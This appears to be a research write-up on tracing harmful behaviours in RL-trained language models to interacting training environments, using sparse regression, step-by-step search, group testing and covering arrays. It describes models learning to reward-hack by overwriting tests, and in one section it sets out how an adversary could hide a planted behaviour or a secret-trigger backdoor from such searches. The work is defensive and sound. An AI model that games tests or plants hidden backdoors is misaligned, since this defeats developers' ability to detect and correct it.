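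Finding the best group can be hard even when each score is quick to compute. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a subset by how much more uncertain the model's prediction would become without it. Finding the highest-scoring subset of a given size is intractable in general, so they switch to a related score with diminishing returns, which measures how much the subset alone would reduce uncertainty. Adding the best remaining example at each step then reaches at least 63% of the highest possible score. But diminishing returns also mean that no second difference is positive, so the related score cannot capture components that are worth more together than separately, such as a jointly needed pair.

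### When the model generates its own data

In supervised fine-tuning, removing one dataset leaves the examples in the others unchanged. In RL, the model learns from its own attempts, so removing an environment changes what the model tries in all the others. A method that extrapolates from recorded attempts can miss this change entirely.

Suppose environment A teaches a model to find test files, and environment B has a verifier that accepts solutions that overwrite the tests. After training on B alone, the model doesn't cheat, because it never finds the tests and so never earns that reward. When it trains on both, many of B's recorded attempts cheat and earn reward. A method that deletes A's attempts but keeps B's would predict that B alone still teaches the model to cheat. It would estimate the second difference as 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, when the true value is +1, and so miss that A and B are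 jointly needed.

Removing an environment can also change how much training the others get. Zarov and colleagues sample environments according to how fast their rewards are changing, because a changing reward suggests that the model is still learning. With their settings, an environment whose trend score is 0.1 higher than another's is sampled 2.7 times as often. If A helps the model make progress in B, removing A changes B's trend and therefore B's share of training. This resembles the fill rule, except that the freed time isn't divided evenly.

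The comparisons with retraining above don't settle how serious the problem is for language models. Heo and colleagues and Min and colleagues tested supervised learning and pre-training. Zhang and colleagues tested RL, but on robot tasks where the model receives a label identifying the task. Such labels make it easier to keep the tasks separate, so habits may spread less between these tasks than between a language model's environments. Nautiyal tried to trace an RL behavior to individual attempts and got different answers for different seeds, which is a further reason for caution.

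A direct test would take fairly little compute. Li and colleagues trained on every combination of math, puzzle and code data, so the true second differences are known, up to noise and differences in settings. Someone with the records of the run on all three datasets could use that run's gradients to estimate the results of the others, then check whether the estimates show the collapse in coding after math and puzzle training.

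### Small models as stand-ins

Training small models avoids these problems, because each run generates its own data. Developers already use small models for other decisions. For example, the Olmo team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model.

But effects can change with scale. Microsoft AI warns that the apparent benefits of new datasets often shrink as the compute budget grows. For pre-training decisions, it therefore trains a series of increasingly large models, starting at 365 million active parameters (those used for each token), and checks whether an improvement persists. This warning is about single changes, and interactions could be even less stable, because a small model may fail to learn one of the two skills that a behavior needs. The pair of training components would then have no joint effect in the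 small model but a large one in the full-size model.

The starting point matters as well as the size, so a small stand-in should begin RL after the same kind of fine-tuning as the large model. In Li and colleagues' experiments, CountDown badly damaged the base model's HumanEval score but hardly affected the instruct version's. The stand-in should also train long enough. In *LegoEnv*, performance on new tasks leveled off by step 40 while the training reward kept rising, so a short run might measure a model's abilities well but miss a reward hack that develops later.

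A developer can check whether small models are good stand-ins by repeating the four runs for a few pairs at two or three sizes. If the second differences keep their sign and rough size, the small models are probably a reasonable guide to the large one. The developer could then test all pairs of 21 environments on small models for about $23,000 at $100 a run, and confirm the most suspicious pair at full size. The model trained on the full mix already exists, so confirmation takes three more runs: one without each component of the pair and one without both. At Olmo's price, those three runs would cost about $680,000, compared with $52 million for testing all pairs at full size, before any repeats to reduce noise.

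## Whether sparsity makes the search feasible

A surrogate with a term for every pair of 50 components has 1,276 unknowns, and ordinary least squares needs at least as many runs. If only a few pairs matter, a developer might find them with far fewer. The argument goes as follows:

1. Only a few groups of components have effects that matter (sparsity).
2. These groups are small.
3. Their members also have main effects (heredity).
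4. Noise between runs is small compared with the effects.
5. The chosen runs include contexts in which the groups act.
6. Therefore, the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of components.

The conclusion can hold without the third premise, but some of the most efficient methods rely on it. The argument works well enough to be useful for pairs when training is fairly repeatable. For larger groups, the growth is still logarithmic, but the factor in front of the logarithm soon becomes too large.

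### Sparse regression

Suppose exactly five of the 1,225 pairs matter. There are about 2 × 10¹³ ways to choose five pairs, so if each run gave only a yes-or-no result, a developer would need at least 45 runs to identify the right five. With 500 components there are about 100 times as many pairs, but the minimum rises only to 78 runs.

The lasso, the usual method of sparse regression, fits all the terms at once but penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most of them to zero. Let P be the number of possible terms and q the number that are really non-zero. With random sets of components and no noise, a common estimate of the number of runs it needs is

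2q ln(P/q) + 1.25q

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar rate for linear datamodels, namely the number of active terms times the logarithm of the number of components.

The terms here are Fourier coefficients, with each component coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent. These terms are uncorrelated when each component is included with probability ½. A jointly needed pair has one coefficient for the pair and one for each member, and adds to the constant. Five pairs with no members in common therefore give q = 5 + 10 + 1 = 16, and the estimate is 160 runs instead of 1,276. With 500 components, the estimate is 307 runs instead of 125,251. At $100 a run, the 160 runs would cost $16,000.

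### Noise and the size of the group

The estimate above ignores noise. Let s again be the standard deviation between runs on the same set. With m runs, each Fourier coefficient has a standard error of at least s/√m. Among P coefficients that are really zero, the largest estimate is typically about √(2 ln P) standard errors from zero. If a real coefficient of size c should be twice as large as that, the developer needs

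m = 8 ln(P) · (s/c)²

If a behavior rises by 20 percentage points when all k members of a group are present, each of the group's Fourier coefficients is 20/2ᵏ points. The table gives the number of runs when the surrogate includes every group of up to k components.

| Components needed (k) | Coefficient (points) | 50 components, s = 5 | 500 components, s = 5 | 50 components, s = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
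| 2 | 5 | 57 | 94 | 2,060 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 318 | 539 | 11,500 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 7,500 | 13,500 | 271,000 |

Increasing the number of components tenfold less than doubles the number of runs needed, as expected from the argument. But each additional member of the group halves the coefficient, which quadruples the runs before counting the growth in the logarithm. Noise matters just as much. At s = 30, which is plausible when only some runs learn to cheat, finding a single pair takes more runs than the surrogate has unknowns. These numbers are minimums, because the effects of other groups act as extra noise until the regression accounts for them.

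### Learning low-order functions from random runs

The Low-Degree Algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan learns from random examples. For n components that interact in groups of at most d, it needs a number of examples proportional to nᵈ log n. *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021) proves that the dependence on n can be reduced to log n.

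Rescale the behavior as f = 2v − 1, so that f lies between −1 and 1, and suppose no group larger than d has a joint effect. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili prove that a developer can learn f to within a mean squared error of ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, from

min{ exp(C d^(3/2) √(log d)) / ε^(d+1), 4d nᵈ/ε } · log(n/δ)

noise-free results on random sets, where C is a constant they don't specify. The procedure is simple:

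1. Estimate every Fourier coefficient of order up to d by averaging the results times the product of the members' signs.
2. Keep the coefficients above a threshold and set the rest to zero.

This works because of the 1931 Bohnenblust–Hille inequality. For a function between −1 and 1 whose groups have at most d members, it limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, each raised to the power 2d/(d + 1), to a bound that depends on d but not on n. Only a limited number of coefficients can therefore exceed any given size, however many components there are. The theorem does not need the first premise, since a bounded function of low order is automatically close to sparse.

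The guarantee is too weak to help with 50 components. An explicit version of the bound is e⁸d²B²ᵈ ln(n/δ)/ε^(d+1), where B is the constant in the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality and is at least 1. A jointly needed pair that adds 20 points has a pair coefficient of 0.1 on the scale of f, so leaving it out adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error. To be sure of detecting it, a developer needs ε = 0.01. With d = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound is then at least 82 billion runs. The Low-Degree Algorithm's bound is 5.8 million runs, and without noise, least squares would recover the whole function from 1,276 well-chosen runs. Even with B = 1, the newer bound becomes smaller than the Low-Degree Algorithm's only at around 6,000 components. These are worst-case guarantees, and the same procedure may need far fewer runs on an ordinary function.

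Two later papers reduce the dependence on d. *Polynomial growth of Bohnenblust–Hille constants on the Hamming cube* (Ivanisvili, 2026) proves that B is at most a constant times d²⁷, and *An $m^{2.943}$ Bohnenblust–Hille Bound on the Boolean Cube* (Slote, Tseng and Volberg, 2026) lowers the exponent to 2.943. Substituting either result into the explicit bound replaces exp(C d^(3/2) √(log d)) with (ad)^(bd), where a and b are constants. But the factor 1/ε^(d+1) remains, and at ε = 0.01 it multiplies the number of runs by 100 for each additional order.

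If two components are in exactly the same runs, no analysis can tell their effects apart. For two given components and N random runs, this happens with probability 1/2ᴺ. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili use this to show that any method needs more than log₂ n runs to give a reliable result for n components, even if there are no interactions.

### Sparse in which terms?

Whether a behavior is sparse depends on how one writes it down. If it needs all of k components, it has one Möbius coefficient, because it is the single product z₁z₂…zₖ. To get the Fourier coefficients, replace each zᵢ with (1 + xᵢ)/2, where xᵢ is +1 or −1. Multiplying out gives 2ᵏ terms, each with weight 1/2ᵏ. Other patterns behave differently, as the counts for five components show:

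| Behavior appears when | Non-zero Möbius coefficients | Non-zero Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| All five are present | 1 | 32 |
| At least one is present | 31 | 32 |
| An odd number are present | 31 | 2 |

A sum of products, the low-rank alternative, needs at most two products for each of these.

In the math, puzzle and code experiment, the seven non-constant Fourier coefficients have sizes between 1.9 and 6.2 points, so none is negligible. The Möbius coefficients are more uneven. The coefficient for the pair of math and puzzle data is −23.22 and the one for the triple is +20.86, while the other five are all below 6.5 in size. Those two terms are enough to describe the main result, the collapse of the code score without code data.

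*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for the case where the Möbius coefficients are sparse. It builds on group testing, which tests items in pools rather than one at a time. Leaving out a pool of components removes every term that contains any of them, so comparing the terms removed by several overlapping pools identifies the components in each term. If K terms of order at most t are non-zero, the method needs a number of results proportional to K · t · log n. The proof assumes that the non-zero terms are scattered at random. Redundant sources violate this assumption because they produce families of overlapping terms. In the two-skill example, two sources for each skill produce nine Möbius coefficients, with orders up to four. The 24-component task of Heidari and colleagues also has redundant sources. On that task, a sparse polynomial surrogate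 with 1,024 runs predicted new subsets less accurately than their tensor networks did with 512.

The Möbius form is also less useful when results are noisy, because the errors of up to 2ᵏ results add up in each coefficient. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sparse Möbius method fails in practice for this reason, and uses Fourier coefficients instead. Having a single Möbius term also doesn't help if the runs seldom include the whole group, as the fifth premise requires. With an inclusion probability of ½, only about five of 160 random runs contain all members of a group of five. At a probability of 0.9, about 94 do, but very few of those runs would reveal redundant sources.

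### How common interactions are

*Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (Li, Sudarsanam and Frey, 2006) surveyed 113 data sets from published experiments. About 41% of main effects were active, compared with about 11% of two-way interactions. The interactions also tended to follow heredity. A pair had an active interaction about 33% of the time if both members had active main effects, 4.5% if only one did, and 0.5% if neither did.

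At these rates, about 20 of 50 components would have main effects and about 92 pairs would interact, so the search would not be very sparse. With q = 113, the lasso estimate is about 690 runs, so sparsity saves a little under half of the 1,276. The survey probably overstates how common interactions are among training components, since experimenters tend to choose a few factors they already expect to matter. But at the same rates, about two of the 92 pairs would have no main effects in either member, and a search that assumes heredity would miss them.

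For training data, Saunshi and colleagues measured interactions without fitting a surrogate. They prove that the squared error of the best linear datamodel equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of order two and above. To estimate this sum, they compare models trained on overlapping random sets. Let ρ measure the overlap, from 0 for independent sets to 1 for identical ones. The average product of two results is then

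B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

where Bᵢ is the sum of the squared coefficients of order i. Measuring this average at a few values of ρ and fitting a curve gives B₀ and B₁, and the rest of the total comes from interactions. The number of runs this takes does not depend on the number of components, so a developer could use it to check for interactions before searching for them. It does grow as 1/ε³ for an error of ε.

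Saunshi and colleagues applied this to 1,000 test examples. For almost half, interactions made up less than a tenth of the total. The linear fit was best where the models were confidently right or wrong, and much worse for examples near the boundary between two answers. However, the total includes B₀, the square of the average result, so a small share for interactions is weaker evidence that components combine additively than it first appears. If an example's result averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 1, interactions would make up only a tenth of the total even if they caused all of the variation.

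They also used a measure similar to log-odds. In their theoretical example, the probability of a correct answer is an S-shaped function of the number of related training examples the model has seen. Removing many of these examples can change the probability far more than the sum of their individual effects, even though there are no interactions on the log-odds scale. A developer who measures the rate of harmful outputs should expect more interactions than these results suggest.

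The limited RL evidence supports the same conclusion. In the math, puzzle and code experiment, main effects account for 62% of the variance in the code score across the eight sets, pairs for 30% and the triple for 8%. Much of this comes from the one unusual run, which nobody has repeated.

The fill rule also makes sparsity less likely, because dilution gives almost every group a small coefficient. The shrink rule or neutral filler avoids this.

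### When heredity holds

If heredity holds, a developer can first estimate the main effects and then consider only groups whose members have them. Jointly needed, redundant and masking pairs all satisfy heredity at an inclusion probability of ½. Larger groups also satisfy it if no component ever reduces the behavior. A component's main effect is the average, over contexts, of the change in behavior from including it. If none of these changes is negative and at least one is positive, the average is positive.

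A positive main effect can still be too small to detect. If a behavior needs five components and each is included with probability ½, each component's main effect is only about 6% of the behavior.

Pairs that cancel are the exception. Adding one member of such a pair produces the behavior if the other is absent and removes it if the other is present. If each component is included with probability p, the main effect of either member is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, which is zero only at p = ½. At p = 0.75 the main effect is −½, so a developer who tries two values of p will notice the pair. In general, if a component's effect depends on only one other component, its main effect is a linear function of p, so it can't be zero at two values of p unless the component has no effect.

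With three or more components, one component's main effect can be zero at every inclusion probability p even though it interacts with others. Suppose A raises a behavior by 10 points if B is present and lowers it by 10 points if C is present. On average, these effects cancel. A surrogate that includes all pairs can still find both interactions, because it doesn't require a component to have a main effect before including its pairs.

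### SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP

Three recent methods use sparsity to find interactions among hundreds of parts. In most of their tests, these are parts of a model's input. A single query consists of hiding some of the words in a prompt and measuring how the model's output changes.

SPEX relies on aliasing, the effect that makes fractional factorial designs ambiguous:

1. Choose 256 sets according to a random rule. The results give 256 sums, each of which mixes many Fourier coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large one.
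2. Repeat the 256 queries after switching certain parts from present to absent or the reverse. A group's coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its members, so the pattern of signs over many such repeats identifies the group. SPEX chooses the switches with an error-correcting code, so that it can still identify the group if noise reverses a few signs.
3. Do all this with three random rules, and subtract the groups already found from the remaining sums.

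With the settings that Kang and colleagues use, SPEX takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n queries. On long inputs, it predicted the model's output up to 20% more accurately than methods that don't model interactions. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences human annotators had marked as necessary. Kang and colleagues caution that SPEX can fail if the function isn't sparse, and that it may need too many queries when each one takes a lot of compute.

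*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to reach the same accuracy. It fits gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) to the results on random subsets, then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients are usually enough. The method was roughly 15% to 25% more accurate than a lasso without interactions.

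Trees find interactions efficiently when heredity holds. A tree splits the data on one component at a time, choosing the split that helps most right away, so it usually finds a group by first splitting on a member with a main effect. To check whether heredity holds in language models, Butler and colleagues listed the groups with the largest coefficients in 20 examples from two tasks. They then removed one member at a time from each group. On average, over 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also on the list.

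This is weaker evidence for heredity than it seems, because any behavior that needs every member of a group, or just any one of them, has Fourier coefficients of equal size for every subgroup of that group. The check mainly shows that the functions don't resemble the odd-number pattern. When Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random groups of five, with no smaller groups, the trees did poorly.

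*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also fits trees but calculates interaction indices directly from them, which is much faster than going through Fourier coefficients. It can then estimate the indices of the trees' prediction errors and add them as a correction. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the best regression method, often by orders of magnitude.

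The correction helps less as groups get larger. Thies and colleagues prove that, for Shapley interactions of order k among n components, the variance of this kind of estimate can grow as nᵏ⁻¹/m, where m is the number of queries. With 50 components, m should therefore be much larger than 50 for pairs, 2,500 for triples and 125,000 for groups of four. They recommend the correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 components. Without it, any group whose members never appear together on a path through a tree gets a score of zero, even if they interact.

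### From model calls to training runs

The table compares the number of queries these methods would take with the number needed to test every pair once in the full mix. For ProxySPEX, it uses the range Butler and colleagues tested, 2 to 8 times n log₂ n.

| Components | SPEX | ProxySPEX | All pairs in the full mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 16,900 | 184 to 738 | 232 |
| 50 | 21,700 | 564 to 2,258 | 1,276 |
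| 400 | 33,200 | 6,915 to 27,660 | 80,201 |

SPEX's run count shows the logarithmic growth most clearly, but it starts so high that with 50 components SPEX needs 17 times as many runs as testing every pair. With 13 or fewer components, it would need more runs than there are subsets. ProxySPEX's run count grows faster than logarithmically because Butler and colleagues assume that the number of active terms grows in proportion to n. If adding environments to a training mix also adds interactions, the first premise fails in the same way.

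These numbers are small for their original purpose. In one experiment, Butler and colleagues switched off different sets of attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter model and measured its accuracy on 120 history questions. All 5,000 queries took about two and a half hours on one GPU, which would cost about $5 at $2 an hour, but 5,000 small training runs at $100 each would cost $500,000.

Hiding the same words from the same model gives essentially the same output every time, while two training runs on the same components can differ by tens of points. Tests that hide words therefore provide little evidence of how well the methods work with noisy training results. Even if a finished model's response to words is sparse, its dependence on training components may not be, because learning from data is a different process from reading a prompt.

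The methods also save computation that a developer doesn't need to save. SPEX avoids listing all possible groups because a prompt with 1,000 words has about 8 trillion groups of five. Fifty components have only 2.1 million, which a computer can list in seconds. When each result requires a training run, it makes more sense to include every pair in the regression, and perhaps every triple, than to use a method that skips some of them.

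Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to training data once, treating the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 as the components. They reused the 300,000 classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues had trained and looked at 60 test images. The strongest redundant pairs were mostly near-duplicates, and the strongest complementary groups often combined images from different classes. These examples are plausible, but they report no accuracy figure and did not retrain without the images to confirm any interaction. Few developers could afford anything close to 300,000 training runs for a language model.

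### An adversary who picks the hard case

Someone who deliberately plants a behavior could try to make these premises false, and heredity is the easiest to violate. Suppose a behavior appears when an odd number of three components are present. The full mix contains all three, so the released model shows the behavior. At an inclusion probability of ½, all the main effects and pair effects are zero, so trees would find no useful first split. But removing any one of the three from the full mix stops the behavior, so the leave-one-out test identifies all of them.

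The attacker needs backup components to defeat leave-one-out. Suppose the behavior needs ten skills and two components teach each one. As in the two-skill example, testing one component at a time finds nothing. But adding a component never reduces the behavior, so all 20 have main effects. Each main effect is 4% of the behavior at an inclusion probability of 0.5, but 14% at 0.77. If the developer varies the probability between runs and keeps the values secret, it is much harder for the attacker to design a group that stays hidden.

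The attacker would also have to control 20 components and make training depend on them in exactly this way, which is difficult because training on the same data gives different results from run to run. Planting about 200 poisoned prompts in a single dataset, as in *Backdoors in RLVR*, is far easier. That attack has a main effect, but a developer will see it only if the evaluation includes the trigger. If the trigger is secret, v(S) is zero for every set the developer tests, so no sparsity assumption can help.

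## Searching step by step for a harmful combination of environments

Factorial designs and random subsets fix every training run in advance. In most investigations, a developer instead starts with a behavior that appears in the model trained on the full mix but not in a model trained on only part of it, then chooses each new run based on the last result.

### Two binary searches

Suppose there are 64 environments and the behavior appears only when environments 11 and 42 are both present. The developer trains on the first k environments for different values of k. The behavior appears whenever k is at least 42, so the developer can find environment 42 by binary search, halving the remaining range with each run. The developer then keeps environment 42 in every run and searches for its partner in the same way.

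| Run | Environments | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32 | no |
| 2 | 1–48 | yes |
| 3 | 1–40 | no |
| 4 | 1–44 | yes |
| 5 | 1–42 | yes |
| 6 | 1–41 | no |
| 7 | 42 | no |
| 8 | 1–20 and 42 | yes |
| 9 | 1–10 and 42 | no |
| 10 | 1–15 and 42 | yes |
| 11 | 1–12 and 42 | yes |
| 12 | 1–11 and 42 | yes |

Runs 5 and 6 differ only in environment 42, and runs 9 and 12 differ only in environment 11. Run 7 shows that environment 42 does not cause the behavior by itself. A thirteenth run, on environments 11 and 42 alone, would test whether the pair is enough to cause it. If it isn't, the developer keeps both and searches for a third component.

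Testing all 2,016 possible pairs in the full mix would take 2,081 runs. The step-by-step search takes twelve, which is close to the minimum, since telling 2,016 pairs apart takes at least 11 yes-or-no results. Under the shrink rule, where dropping a component shortens training, the twelve runs together use about as much compute as five full runs.

### When the assumptions fail

The search assumes that adding components never removes the behavior, that each run gives a clear yes or no, and that only one pair is responsible. Even if these assumptions fail, binary search ends with two sets that differ in one component and give different results. That component therefore matters in at least one context, but perhaps not in the full mix.

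The assumption that only one pair causes the behavior fails when environments are redundant. If environment 50 can substitute for 42, the search still returns 42 and 11, but removing 42 from the full mix no longer stops the behavior. In the two-skill example, components 1 and 2 each teach one skill, and components 3 and 4 each teach the other. The search returns 3 and 1, but removing both leaves 2 and 4, which also produce the behavior.

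The search finds a set of components that is enough to cause the behavior, but a developer who wants to stop the behavior needs a set whose removal stops it. The same method can find such a set if the developer removes the first k components from the full mix instead of training only on them. In the two-skill example, removing component 1 changes nothing and removing components 1 and 2 stops the behavior, so this search returns 1 and 2.

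Masking can also make the search return an environment that isn't needed. Suppose environment 30 suppresses the behavior and environment 55 undoes the suppression. The search then returns 55, 42 and 11, although 11 and 42 are enough to cause the behavior by themselves. A run on just those two would show that 55 matters only when 30 is present. Dilution under the fill rule can have a similar effect.

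Results can also be unclear when many components each contribute a little. Suppose each of the 64 environments raises the rate of the behavior by half a point, and the developer counts any rate above 15% as a yes. The search will single out environment 31, even though it has the same effect as the others. The developer could spot the mistake by looking at the measured rates, which would rise steadily with k instead of jumping.

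### How many repeats noise requires

Suppose the behavior's rate averages 5% without the pair and 25% with it, and the developer puts the cutoff at 15%. If results on the same set have a standard deviation s of 5 percentage points, a single run lands on the wrong side of the cutoff 2.3% of the time. Over twelve steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 24%. The table shows how many runs it takes to reduce that chance to 5%, if the developer averages the same number of runs at each step.

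| s (points) | Runs per step | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 24 |
| 10 | 7 | 84 |
| 30 | 63 | 756 |

One-sided noise is much easier to handle. Suppose the behavior never appears without the pair but appears in only half of the runs with it. One run that shows the behavior is then enough to confirm that the pair is present, so a step needs repeating only if the behavior doesn't appear. With at most eight runs per step, the search takes about 54 runs on average and has less than a 3% chance of error.

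The developer should also repeat the two runs that started the investigation, in case their results were due to chance. In *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023) studied 13,600 automated searches at Google for the change responsible for a new software test failure. In about 40% of them, no change was responsible because the test had failed by chance. Repeating every test during the search improved accuracy only up to a point, while the computation required kept rising.

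Henderson and colleagues instead give each candidate a probability and update it after every result, so a later result can correct an earlier mistake. When a change was responsible, their method found it 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for plain binary search. The advantage was much larger when no change was responsible.

*Git Bayesect*, a tool that hauntsaninja described in March 2026, applies the same idea to behaviors that change in frequency, such as a machine-learning evaluation that used to pass 95% of the time and now passes 75%. It works even if neither rate is known in advance, but it assumes a single change point, so finding a pair would take two searches.

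Such methods save little when there are few candidates. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) presents a search that needs close to the theoretical minimum number of samples when there are very many candidates. In experiments, it beat simple repetition for 1,000 or more candidates, and it used 2.3 times fewer samples for a billion. With 64 environments, repeating each step is a reasonable choice.

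### Delta debugging

Programmers have a similar problem when a program stops working after many changes. Zeller (1999) introduced delta debugging in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* and used it to find the one change that caused a failure among 178,000 changed lines of the GDB debugger. The method works as follows:

1. Split the changes into two halves and test each half alone.
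2. If one half causes the failure, continue within that half.
3. If neither does, the failure needs changes from both halves. Search each half separately while keeping all of the other half in place.

Zeller calls the third case interference. In an example with eight changes, where changes 3 and 6 are both needed, the method finds the pair in seven tests. If only one change is responsible, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of changes. At worst, when every change is needed, the method takes just under two tests per change.

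With the 64 environments, delta debugging takes 16 runs, four more than the prefix search. But the developer can search the two halves at the same time, and every run after the first two includes at least 33 environments. The prefix search tests environment 11 in a run with only 12 environments, which may behave less like the full mix.

Searching the halves separately can fail if there are two harmful pairs. Suppose environments 11 and 50 together cause the behavior, and so do 20 and 42. The search of the first half returns 11, because 50 is present throughout, and the search of the second half returns 42, because 20 is present. But 11 and 42 do not cause the behavior together. This example is an exception to Zeller's statement that after interference the method still returns a set that causes the failure, though perhaps not the smallest one. The prefix search avoids the problem because it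 keeps 42 in place while looking for its partner, so it returns 20 and 42.

Some combinations of changes produce a program that can't run. The equivalent in training is a run that crashes or diverges. An extended version of delta debugging handles these cases by dividing the changes into smaller groups, since a set that differs only slightly from a working one is more likely to work. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) extends the method to also isolate the difference between a passing case and a failing one. In training, these would be two similar mixes, only one of which produces the behavior.

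### Pairs as a hidden graph

Group testing began in the Second World War, when US health officials pooled blood samples and tested individuals only if their pool was positive. To find pairs, we can treat each component as a point and draw a line between two points if they cause the behavior together. A run on a set S then shows whether S contains both ends of any line. Researchers call finding the lines from such runs "learning a hidden graph", and they have studied it for chemicals that react only in certain combinations.

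*Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (Angluin and Chen, 2006) proves that binary search finds a group of r components among n in r log₂ n runs. Among 64 components, finding a pair takes 12 runs and finding a group of five takes 30. The number of runs grows slowly because the search starts from a full mix that already contains the whole group, so each step compares the full behavior with none of it, however many components the group has.

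To find more pairs, the developer tests sets that contain none of the known ones. If such a set shows the behavior, it must contain a new pair, which another binary search can find. *Learning a Hidden Graph Using O(log N) Queries per Edge* (Angluin and Chen, 2004) shows that finding all m pairs takes a number of runs proportional to m log n. Groups of different sizes are much harder to find because known pairs can hide a larger group. Most sets that contain the whole group also contain a pair that produces the behavior anyway. In the worst case, the number of runs grows at least as fast as (2m/r)^(r/2), where r is the size of the largest group.

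In these searches, a developer has to wait for each result before choosing the next run. If exactly one pair is responsible, the developer can instead do all the runs at once. *Finding a Hidden Edge* (Kupfer and Nisan, 2022) gives a design that needs 4 log₂ n runs for n components, or 24 runs for 64 components. But if several pairs may be responsible, a fixed batch needs at least one run for every possible pair, or 2,016 runs for 64 components, to guarantee identifying even one responsible pair.

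Allowing a few rounds reduces this number quickly. With r rounds, it is proportional to r · n^(2/r). For 64 components, this gives 128 for two rounds and 48 for three, before multiplying by a constant factor. Choosing the sets at random also reduces it when n is large, but the explicit bound Kupfer and Nisan prove for a single random batch is in the millions for 64 components.

Using several rounds instead of one also greatly reduces the number of runs a developer needs to find every pair. *On Learning Graphs with Edge-Detecting Queries* (Abasi and Bshouty, 2018) proves that a single round needs at least on the order of m² log n runs, while three rounds need only on the order of m log n.

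### Covering arrays

Software testers often use a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of values for any t factors occurs at least once. When each component is either present or absent, *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* by Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues defines the array as a table of zeros and ones in which any t columns contain all 2ᵗ patterns. With t = 2, every pair of components needs at least one test with both present, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with neither.

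Very few runs can achieve this. SageMath's *Covering arrays*, a software manual, gives an array that covers all pairs of 20 components in eight runs. For 64 components, ten are enough:

- One run includes nothing, so both members of every pair are absent. This is the starting model and needs no training.
- Each component appears in exactly five of the other nine runs, and no two components appear in the same five. There are 126 ways to choose five runs out of nine, which is plenty for 64 components.
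- Any two components occur together at least once, because two groups of five runs out of nine must overlap. Each also occurs without the other, because their groups differ.

If a pair causes the behavior whenever both members are present, at least one run will show the behavior. But the array's nine yes-or-no results can't identify which of the 2,016 pairs is responsible, because they have only 512 possible patterns. *Finding minimum locating arrays using a CSP solver* (2019) gives a small software example in which the passing tests rule out three of six suspect pairs of settings and leave the other three undecided. A locating array adds enough tests to identify the responsible combinations, provided their number doesn't exceed a limit fixed in advance.

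Covering arrays are less useful for training than for software. A program's setting can have only one value at a time, so testers need many tests to cover every pair of values, whereas a single training run on the full mix already covers every pair of components. Additional runs are useful mainly for finding behaviors that a component masks in the full mix, which could return if the developer later dropped that component.

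### How many factors software failures involve

Testers limit themselves to small groups because most known software failures involve few factors. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analyzed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls, and the most complex of those failures needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six.

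But testing pairs was not always enough. In software for a NASA spacecraft, testing all pairs found over 80% of some kinds of bugs but only about half of others. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends testing combinations of four to six factors. An older NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

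I think these numbers are a weak reason to look for pairs before larger groups of training components, because they come from programs. A program's code often contains explicit conditions, such as a failure when one value is zero and another is below some limit, but a trained model has no such list. Its behavior may instead depend on many environments that each slightly strengthen a hidden tendency.

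The software data also describe inputs to a finished program, which are more like a model's prompts than its training data. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing combinations may work less well when failures depend on the order of events, and the order of training can change a model's behavior considerably. Failures that need many conditions may also be underrepresented because they are harder to notice and diagnose. Only 109 of the 342 recalls contained enough information to count the conditions.

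### One run at a time or all at once

If each run gives a clear result and only one pair causes the behavior, step-by-step search needs 12 runs and a one-batch design needs 24. The developer can choose the sets in the batch at random. If they draw 24 random sets from the 64 environments, including each environment with probability ⅔, they can identify the pair from the results at least 97% of the time.

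The same batch of 24 runs works for every behavior the developer measures. A step-by-step search can follow only one behavior, although another search can reuse some of its runs. Separate searches for three unrelated behaviors would take about 36 runs, about 12 more than the single batch.

Noise can remove the advantage of step-by-step search even for one behavior. The table assumes 64 environments and a behavior that rises by 20 points when all the required environments are present. The search repeats each step often enough to keep its total chance of error at 5%. The random subsets include each environment with probability 0.75 when two are required and 0.9 when five are. They put each required environment's main effect five standard errors from zero.

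| Components needed | s (points) | Step-by-step search | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 24 | about 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 756 | about 570 |
| 5 | 5 | 90 | about 170 |
| 5 | 30 | 2,340 | about 1,600 |

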